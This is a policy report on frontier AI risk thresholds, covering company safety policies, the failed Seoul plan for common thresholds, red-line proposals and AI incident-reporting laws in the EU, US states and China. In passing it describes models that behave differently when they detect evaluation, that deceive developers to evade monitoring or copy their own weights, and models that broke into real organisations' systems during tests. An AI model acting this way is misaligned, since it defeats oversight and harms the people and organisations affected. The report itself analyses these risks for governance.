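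Suppose a signatory in California has adopted the lower of Anthropic's two biological thresholds. In a trial, its newest, unreleased model helps a group of science undergraduates through laboratory tasks that a second group, using only a search engine, mostly fails to complete. The result worries the company's biologists, but the trial was small and used harmless tasks in place of the dangerous ones.

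The company itself has to decide whether the model has crossed the line. Anthropic (2026) described much the same problem when it revised its policy. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not prove that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, therefore have to make a judgement call. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the group that advises them.

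In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without being sure that its models needed them. A company with less money or a rival close behind could conclude from the same test results that it didn't need the safeguards, and still keep its Seoul commitments.

If the Californian company decides that its model has crossed the threshold, the commitments do not oblige it to tell anyone by any date. It should share details with the US government "as appropriate", which could mean that evening or eight months later. They do not require it to tell the British or South Korean governments or the EU, even if it plans to sell the model there. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any external body, although its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering its legal duties, has a section on reporting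 critical safety incidents.

Even Anthropic's policy leaves a gap for unreleased models. Anthropic promises a public Risk Report every three to six months on the models it has released. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days if a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, but only if those risks come from misaligned behaviour or automated research. An unreleased model that crossed the biological threshold would not trigger that deadline.

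When one company's model crosses its threshold, other companies don't have to do anything, including test their own models for the same ability. A rival with an equally capable model and a higher threshold may still release it. The rival may hear about the danger, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about "capabilities of concern". No Chinese developer is part of that agreement. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared information successfully, but did not say which members or what the information was about.

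Finally, the company could decide that its threshold was in the wrong place. The preamble to the commitments allows signatories' approaches to "evolve" if the signatories publish the changes and their reasons. Anthropic rewrote its higher biological threshold in May 2026 to cover models that can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists. It wrote in its changelog that this was "to better track the threat model of concern". Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy of each new version, so anyone can see what it altered, but no outsider had to agree to the May 2026 change.

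The danger is plausible. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have helped develop such weapons.

OpenAI has also acted on one of its own thresholds, though for cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its Critical threshold. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out novel attacks from a general instruction. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of results. It then tightened security around Astra, paused internal work that did not yet meet the new standard,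 set up monitoring of all the model's agentic uses, and said that it would work with government agencies on tests.

OpenAI was quick and open about this, and its framework did not require proof before it acted. But it chose the steps itself and will also judge whether they are sufficient. It did not stop developing Astra altogether, and other developers had no corresponding duty to check their own models.

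### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. This closely matched paragraph IV. Version 3.0 of its policy, published on 24 February, removed that commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research organisation GovAI called the new version the most significant update to the policy yet.

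Anthropic gave three reasons. The ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and attention in Washington had shifted to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards that future models might need were beyond what any single company could provide. For example, the research organisation RAND had judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

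Anthropic also argued in the policy that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still plans to maintain its existing protections against biological misuse unconditionally. It will delay development in two situations: when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and when all its leading competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold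 for automating AI research. Anthropic would not be obliged to delay development if a model crossed only a biological threshold, although it says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases too.

This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, because paragraph IV made no exception for what competitors might do. But the signatories had reserved the right to change their approaches if they explained the changes, and Anthropic did so at length. It arguably followed the procedure for revising its promise while giving up much of what it had promised.

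Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that it had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is a fair answer to the charge of a broken promise, but it also means the earlier commitment was weaker than many readers had thought. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had replaced hard barriers to release with "reasonable-to-us arguments".

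The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. One of its reviewers thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". When several companies make their safeguards depend on what their rivals do, inaction by one gives the others a reason to relax their own. Stelling and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that this could lower standards at all of them.

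### Should companies set their own thresholds?

The best argument for company-set thresholds is that companies can act faster than governments. Ministers missed their own deadline for draft thresholds, whereas OpenAI added new security controls within days of worrying test results. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace few legislatures could match.

Companies also know their own models best. They can test a model during training, remove its safeguards to see the most harmful things it can do, and watch how millions of customers use it. As Clifford pointed out, they know less about the most extreme biological and cyber threats. That is a reason to bring in government experts, but not necessarily to stop companies from setting the thresholds.

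Voluntary thresholds also let companies revise them as they learn. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, it decided that the level it had chosen did not warrant them, and that reaching it should prompt further testing instead. It has revised its definition of automated research twice in 2026, because the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a parliament had written the 2023 thresholds into law, officials might now be enforcing one that Anthropic itself thinks is set at the wrong level.

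Companies decide for themselves when a threshold is in the wrong place. In May 2025, the month it first switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed what they had to protect against. The security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from many users getting round a model's safeguards, which was much more likely to happen through a trick that works on the public version than through theft. This may well be right, but a company that had found the old standard too hard to meet in time would make the same change, and outsiders have no good way to tell whether that happened here. Mowshowitz concluded that the requirements had "changed somewhat when inconvenient".

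The same problem applies when a company reports success. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its own weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to try. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. This is probably a real advance, but Anthropic chose the goal, built the system, ran the comparison and announced the result.

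The arguments for speed and learning strongly support letting companies propose thresholds and tighten them immediately. They give much less support to letting a company loosen a threshold, or decide that its own model is below it, without anyone else's agreement. Waiting a month for permission to relax a safeguard loses a company some sales, but relaxing it wrongly may endanger people who had no part in the decision.

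Anthropic accepts much of this. It writes in its own policy that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he called for laws on testing, auditing and the pace of development. Anthropic has also begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who would be well placed to notice a model crossing a threshold. But under version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, and the board approves any change to the thresholds.

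## Why governments never agreed common thresholds

Governments never agreed common thresholds because they left the question to experts who had no authority to settle it, and political support had faded by the time those experts reported. Agreement was also difficult because nobody can yet measure with much confidence how dangerous a model is. Governments have explained only part of this. They gave no reason for leaving the Seoul plan out of the Paris Statement, so several of the usual explanations are inferences by outside observers.

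### What became of the Seoul plan

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready before the Paris summit but did not put anyone in charge of the work. The OECD, together with researchers from GovAI and the University of Oxford, came closest to taking it on. Its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which opened in July 2024, described thresholds as decision points that "trigger a response, action, or escalation". Only 45 people took part before it closed in October.

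That autumn, the same team surveyed experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify (1.56), governments could enforce (1.46) and countries would harmonise (1.14). They firmly rejected letting companies alone set thresholds (−1.43), which is roughly the arrangement the Seoul summit produced.

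This was useful groundwork, but none of the survey's 13 questions was about where a threshold should lie. A minister could have learned from it that a threshold should be enforceable, but not what level to set.

On 14 November 2024, the OECD's expert group on the future of AI discussed the early results. According to the OECD (2025) summary of the meeting, some participants doubted that thresholds were always the right tool. The group also considered a project for 2025 to identify technically achievable and politically feasible "red lines", or absolute limits, but leaned towards writing scenarios of how AI might develop.

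Two meetings followed in San Francisco a week later. The first was the inaugural meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* presented this as preparation for the Paris summit. The network announced the results of its first joint test of models and over $11 million for research on synthetic content, but no thresholds. The network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) mentions thresholds only as one example of a criterion for judging risk, and network members "retain flexibility" to adapt their own assessments.

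At the second meeting, about 100 people from companies and research organisations discussed the companies' safety frameworks. The AI Security Institute's call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, asked "Who should set thresholds and why?" The meeting took place less than three months before the Paris summit, which left little time to agree on an answer.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wanted governments to settle on common thresholds in Paris. Its paper *AI risk thresholds* proposed interim thresholds based on a few worrying abilities, such as helping to synthesise biological agents or improving the model's own code, combined with a limit on the computing power used in training. Countries would refine the thresholds over time and create national regulators to apply them by the end of 2025.

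Dennis and colleagues at GovAI thought that securing the existing commitments might matter more than strengthening them, because asking for too much could drive countries away while a new American administration was taking office. So even people who wanted the safety work to succeed had reasons not to press for thresholds that winter.

In Paris, the plan ended as a discussion among experts. The British institute and the OECD invited AI companies, researchers, EU officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists the questions they left open, including how to measure each kind of threshold and "what actions should be taken if thresholds are crossed". Schuett and colleagues published their full results in August 2025, six months after the ministers' deadline.

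The Chinese government had no representative in any of this work. China had not signed the ministers' statement, and it belongs to neither the OECD nor the network of institutes. Even if the experts had produced a complete set of thresholds on time, diplomats would still have had to persuade China, one of the two leading AI powers, to accept thresholds it had no part in choosing.

### Compute, capability and risk

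Most proposals define thresholds by the computing power used to train a model, by what the model can do in tests, or by an estimate of the harm it may cause. The first threshold in the table comes from the EU's AI Act, and the rest are illustrative.

| Basis | Example of a threshold | When a developer can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training | Before training starts | Efficient models that are dangerous below the limit |
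| Tested capability | Novices succeed at a hazardous laboratory task twice as often with the model as with a search engine | During and after training | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Estimated risk | More than 10 expected deaths a year | Whenever experts can estimate the probability | Dangers that nobody has foreseen |

Compute thresholds are the easiest to apply. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, and outsiders can verify the figure. But governments have not agreed on a number. The EU uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that pose systemic risk, while an American executive order of 2023 used 10²⁶, ten times as many. President Trump revoked that order three weeks before the Paris summit.

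Compute is also a poor measure of capability, because developers keep getting more from the same computing power. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often "considerably less". The old American threshold would have missed most of them. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. That is one commentator's inference, and Anthropic's largest models may well exceed the figure, but compute thresholds can still miss capable models. Governments could lower the threshold, but it would then cover many harmless models too.

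The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed disagreed more about compute thresholds than about anything else. They broadly agreed that compute should not be the only basis for judging whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20). Many saw it as a reasonable first filter for choosing models to test more closely (0.68).

Capability thresholds are closer to what worries governments, which is what somebody could do with a model. They apply equally to a large model and an efficient small one. Their weakness is that passing a test is poor evidence that a model is safe. The testers may not have found the right instructions or given the model the right tools, and a criminal with more time may do better.

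Models can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), expects "further increases in evaluation and training awareness" as models improve. If a model refuses a dangerous request because it looks like a test, but helps a real customer who makes the same request, its score will put it on the wrong side of the threshold. Testing more often would not solve this, because every test would have the same flaw.

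A risk threshold is a limit on expected harm, which experts estimate by multiplying the probability of an event by its severity. Suppose governments will accept no more than 10 expected deaths a year from any one model. One expert thinks a new model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill 20,000 people. The expected toll is 0.0001 × 20,000, or 2 deaths a year, so the model is under the limit. A second expert looks at the same test results and puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, which raises the expected toll to 20 deaths a year and puts the model over the limit.

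No attack of this kind has happened, so past cases cannot settle that argument. Multiplying probability by deaths also hides the difference between frequent small harms and rare large ones, which most governments would care about. A 1 in 2 chance each year of an accident that kills 4 people has the same expected toll as the first expert's estimate, 2 deaths a year, but a health minister would prepare for the two very differently. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for separate thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22).

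Other industries use risk thresholds. The American aviation regulator allows no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely. At the Paris discussion, some participants pointed out that AI models are new, change constantly and have countless uses, so there is little past data to calculate such a figure from. Others replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people started to discuss its thresholds.

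A sensible compromise is to use estimates of risk to decide which capabilities matter, and then test for those capabilities. Governments would at least have to state how much harm they would tolerate. But somebody would still have to convert a test score into a probability of disaster, and the two experts in the example disagreed on that conversion.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. The limits would be based partly on log-perplexity, or loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, the first task developers train it to do. A lower number means better predictions and usually a more capable model. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity fell to between about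 0.70 and 0.68.

OpenAI's proposal has much of what the summit texts lacked, namely a measurable condition, a party that must act on it and a required response. But companies do not yet measure the condition in the same way. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic splits words into more pieces than OpenAI does. Each piece is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than equally capable ones from OpenAI. Measuring the error per character would fix this, but companies would also need to use the same test text, and OpenAI measured its models on its own private code.

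Model performance is also changing fast. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take 11 months at the earlier rate and about seven weeks at the later one, which is less time than governments usually need to arrange a summit.

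Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss figures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss "an excellent research tool" but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss also covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach models to solve science problems and write software, and a model could gain a dangerous skill during this stage without any change in its loss. Despite these limitations, the two companies were comparing figures 21 months after governments had missed their deadline.

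### Competition, secrecy and national rules

In a survey by Schuett and colleagues, respondents who worked for companies supported external oversight less than other respondents did. They agreed weakly (0.5) that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while the others agreed strongly (1.33). They were slightly against using compute to select models for further scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

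Commercial competition is an obvious reason for this gap. A threshold that stops one company's model gives its rivals time to catch up, and a threshold that applies in only one country gives foreign competitors the same advantage. In *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026), Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, blamed the lack of global agreement on "fragmented geopolitics, intense competition" and the drive for more profitable AI. Her explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference, and no government has given competition as its reason for abandoning the Seoul plan.

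Secrecy also makes common thresholds harder to agree on, because governments cannot tell whether two companies have reached the same point without comparing results that both would rather keep private. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but decided that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. The safety institutes wrote in their joint statement that anyone handling sensitive information should consider commercial interests. Tests for biological weapons add a security problem, since a detailed account of what a model got right could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world "can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes three public measures, including the share of AI research that AI itself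 performs. These would let outsiders follow the pace of development, but they don't include a level at which anyone must act.

The role of national law is better documented. Ministers at Seoul spoke of managing risks within their own jurisdictions, and the institutes later reserved the right to follow domestic frameworks. This is reasonable for governments that answer to their own voters and courts, but it left each country free to act at a different level of risk or not at all.

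The hosts' priorities changed as well. Paris had already widened the agenda, and by February 2026, according to Perrigo, the New Delhi summit was as much a trade fair and an advertisement for India's AI industry as a diplomatic meeting. Technology companies announced deals with Indian firms throughout the week, and their chief executives spoke mostly about India's potential. This was a rational use of the summit for India, which has few frontier developers of its own and gains more from investment and access to models than from negotiating the point at which an American company should stop training one.

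LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reports Downing Street's explanation for not signing in Paris. The explanation does not mention thresholds, although Britain had promoted the idea more than anyone.

### The American and Chinese positions

The United States has openly opposed international rules on AI. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Michael Kratsios of the White House said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. American diplomats again rejected international controls on the technology at the UN Security Council in September, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

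This makes common thresholds very unlikely for as long as the policy lasts, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier failures. The Biden administration had signed the Seoul statement and hosted the institutes' first meeting in November 2024, yet the plan had produced no draft thresholds by the time Trump took office, three weeks before Paris. The project was already late, and after the change of government its most important participant opposed it.

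Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Perrigo that other countries have little leverage to force a global conversation because almost all frontier models come from the United States and a few from China. This explanation is also an inference, but it fits the undemanding declaration from New Delhi.

China's stated position is the opposite. Its foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative supports testing AI according to risk level and discussing an international governing body within the UN. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also calls for countries to share information on AI safety risks and develop emergency responses. Neither document proposes a specific threshold.

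Fu Cong, China's representative at the Security Council, repeated the theme in September 2026, warning against "digital hegemony" by major powers and calling AI "a shared asset for all humanity". China also argued there that technology companies should submit to public regulation. Beijing's preference for the UN may help explain why it stayed out of the Seoul texts, but this reason does not appear in the official documents. China also risks little by endorsing global controls while the United States is certain to block them. A better test of its position would be whether it would let foreign inspectors see a Chinese model's test results.

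### Three objections to fixed international triggers

Some experts think that governments were right not to set thresholds, because the science is too young. If testers cannot reliably tell what a model can do, an international threshold would make a guess legally binding, and countries might then stop looking for a better one. CFG answered that regulators in radiology and food safety have set interim limits by expert consensus where data were scarce, and that imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none. This reply is persuasive for thresholds that lead to more testing, but weaker for a threshold that would shut down a company's main product, because a court would reasonably ask for better evidence than expert consensus.

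A second objection is that any number will soon be out of date. The history of compute limits and the sudden fall in OpenAI's loss both support this. International agreements are especially slow to update, because every government has to approve each revision. CFG proposed that the summits revise the thresholds regularly, but after the change of direction in Paris, no summit was willing to. Governments could instead put lasting duties, such as whom to notify and how quickly, in an agreement and let a technical body update the numbers. They would then have to trust that body with real power, which the United States currently refuses to do.

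The third concerns false alarms. Suppose developers test 200 models a year, of which two are dangerous. The test identifies both but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 198, or about ten. Ten of the twelve alarms would be false, even though the test is right about 95% of the time. After stopping ten harmless models, officials would find it hard to persuade anyone to act on later alarms.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response they trigger. A few weeks of extra testing for ten harmless models is tolerable, but a permanent ban is not. The experts in the survey strongly agreed that companies should examine a model further if it exceeded a risk threshold (1.49), but were exactly neutral (0.00) on a strict rule against releasing it. Participants at the OECD's November meeting said that thresholds work best where danger rises steeply beyond a certain value. If the risk from AI rises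 gradually, two models on either side of a threshold may be almost equally dangerous, and several levels with increasingly strict responses make more sense than a single threshold.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners have since proposed a simpler approach, in which governments agree on limits that AI must never cross. In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including former heads of state and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They asked governments to agree on the limits by the end of 2026 and enforce them robustly. The call includes examples, such as prohibiting AI systems that copy themselves or control nuclear weapons, but governments would negotiate the final list.

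A developer could cross one of the thresholds that ministers planned at Seoul and carry on if its safeguards were good enough. Schuett and colleagues, by contrast, define a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. This removes the question of whether the developer has done enough, which companies now decide for themselves.

There is some evidence that Chinese and Western experts could agree on such limits. In March 2024, scientists from both sides proposed five at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of private meetings:

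- **Replication.** No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power.** None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons.** None should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- **Cyberattacks.** None should be able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
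- **Deception.** None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

These are clearer than anything governments signed, but most still need a measurement. "Substantially" is as hard to measure as the ministers' "meaningfully", and two regulators could disagree about what counts as undue influence. The line on deception is the hardest to enforce, because a system that successfully deceived its regulators would appear safe to them. Absolute bans can also prevent useful work, as an expert at the OECD's meeting warned. For example, a ban on systems capable of serious cyberattacks could also rule out systems that find flaws so that engineers can repair them.

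The surveyed experts nevertheless supported firmer action for red lines than for other thresholds. They agreed that a company whose model crosses a red line should notify an independent public body (1.35) and pause development and deployment until the model is back within the limit (1.27). They supported a pause less strongly for models that cross ordinary capability thresholds (0.83), even where the company had no adequate safeguards.

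The campaigners' deadline for an agreement is the end of December 2026. After the American statement at the Security Council in September, they have almost no chance of getting the United States to join by then, and an agreement without it would leave out the country where most of the leading developers are based.

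## Reporting duties in national and regional law, and the 2026 break-ins as a test

Governments never agreed on common thresholds, but some legislatures have written their own incident thresholds into law. The European Union and California already require developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027. These laws supply much of what the summit texts lacked, including a named recipient for reports and penalties for failing to report.

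In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. California's law probably did not require a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt. EU law can require a report even when nobody is injured, but some lawyers dispute that it covers tests.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The EU's AI Act contains a detailed reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. It also contains a much briefer duty for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These are mainly models above the Act's compute threshold, so the duty applies to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

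Both duties depend on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3(49) of the Act, which Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* shows alongside the rules for high-risk systems. An incident or malfunction is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
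- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

An incident can therefore be serious even if nobody is hurt. But some harm must have occurred, so a near miss does not count.

Article 73 requires a company that provides a high-risk system to report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a kind of product safety regulator, in the country where it happened. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets the deadlines. A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days if someone has died and to two days if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. A company that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate,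 and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

The Act gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to publish guidance on this duty. The Commission issued a draft on 26 September, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The duty will have little practical effect for some time because the main rules for high-risk systems have been postponed. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

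Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also report them to national authorities "as appropriate". The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until a year later.

The article does not set a number of days, but a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025 does. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to send a first report within two days if their model has disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the other harms. The code counts cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights to another computer as possible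 breaches. Signatories also promise to update their report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has not accepted the five-day limit and must show some other way that it complies with Article 55.

### Three American states with the same definition

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a "frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of incident:

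- **Compromised weights.** Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
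- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it.

Deception is the only item on the list that does not require harm, so it is the only one that could include a near miss. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

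New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word but shortened the deadline. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer has 72 hours to report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This period starts when the developer decides that an incident has occurred or has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second condition prevents a company from gaining time by delaying its conclusion. In *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the law firm Wiley contrasted the 72 hours with California's 15 days and called provisions like this "a marked departure".

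The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 72-hour limit but requires developers to tell both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. According to Digital Policy Alert, it takes effect on the same day as New York's law.

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In both states, these fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must also report incidents, but it would not face these fines for failing to do so.

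In all three states, large developers must also send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, whether or not an incident has occurred. This is the closest the state laws come to requiring developers to report that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But the developer sets the threshold and carries out the assessment, and a summary could arrive almost three months after a worrying test result.

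Anthropic's figures on training compute suggest that the definition of a frontier model may also leave out some of the models that matter most. None of the three laws would cover an incident involving a model below the 10²⁶ threshold, however capable the model, although California and Illinois encourage developers to report such incidents voluntarily. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update the definition.

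### China's general cybersecurity rules

China relies mainly on cybersecurity rules that were not written for frontier models. Under measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 1 November 2025, operators of computer networks must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

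These deadlines are much shorter than any in the European or American laws. But the duty falls on the organisation whose network suffered the incident. If one company's model broke into another's servers, the victim would have to report the damage, and might not know that an AI model was responsible.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI require AI companies to tell the authorities when they find illegal content on their services. This duty concerns what a chatbot produces for the public. The measures also exempt research and development that a company has not turned into a public service in China, so they would not cover a laboratory accident with an unreleased model.

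### The laws side by side

| Law | Start date | What a company must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | High-risk duties postponed to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Regulator in the country where the incident occurred | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
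| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Same definition as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
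| China's cybersecurity incident measures | 1 November 2025 | Serious incidents on the operator's own network | Provincial regulator, for most operators | 4 hours for most operators |

### What happens to a report

In the EU, a national regulator that receives a report about a high-risk system must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission, even if it has decided to do nothing. If the incident involves fundamental rights, the regulator must also inform the national bodies that protect them. Reports about general-purpose models go directly to the AI Office. Information from both kinds of report therefore reaches a central body that serves 27 countries, which no other law in the table provides for.

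The duty to share information applies only within the EU. Article 78 of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them. If a company told the AI Office that its model had attacked a bank in Toronto, the Commission could tell a Canadian regulator with which it had such an arrangement, but it would not have to.

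In California, developers file confidential reports with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a channel described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review each developer's report, but the law does not require it to do anything more. The office or the attorney general may forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and national security. The list of recipients does not include foreign governments or other developers whose models might have the same fault.

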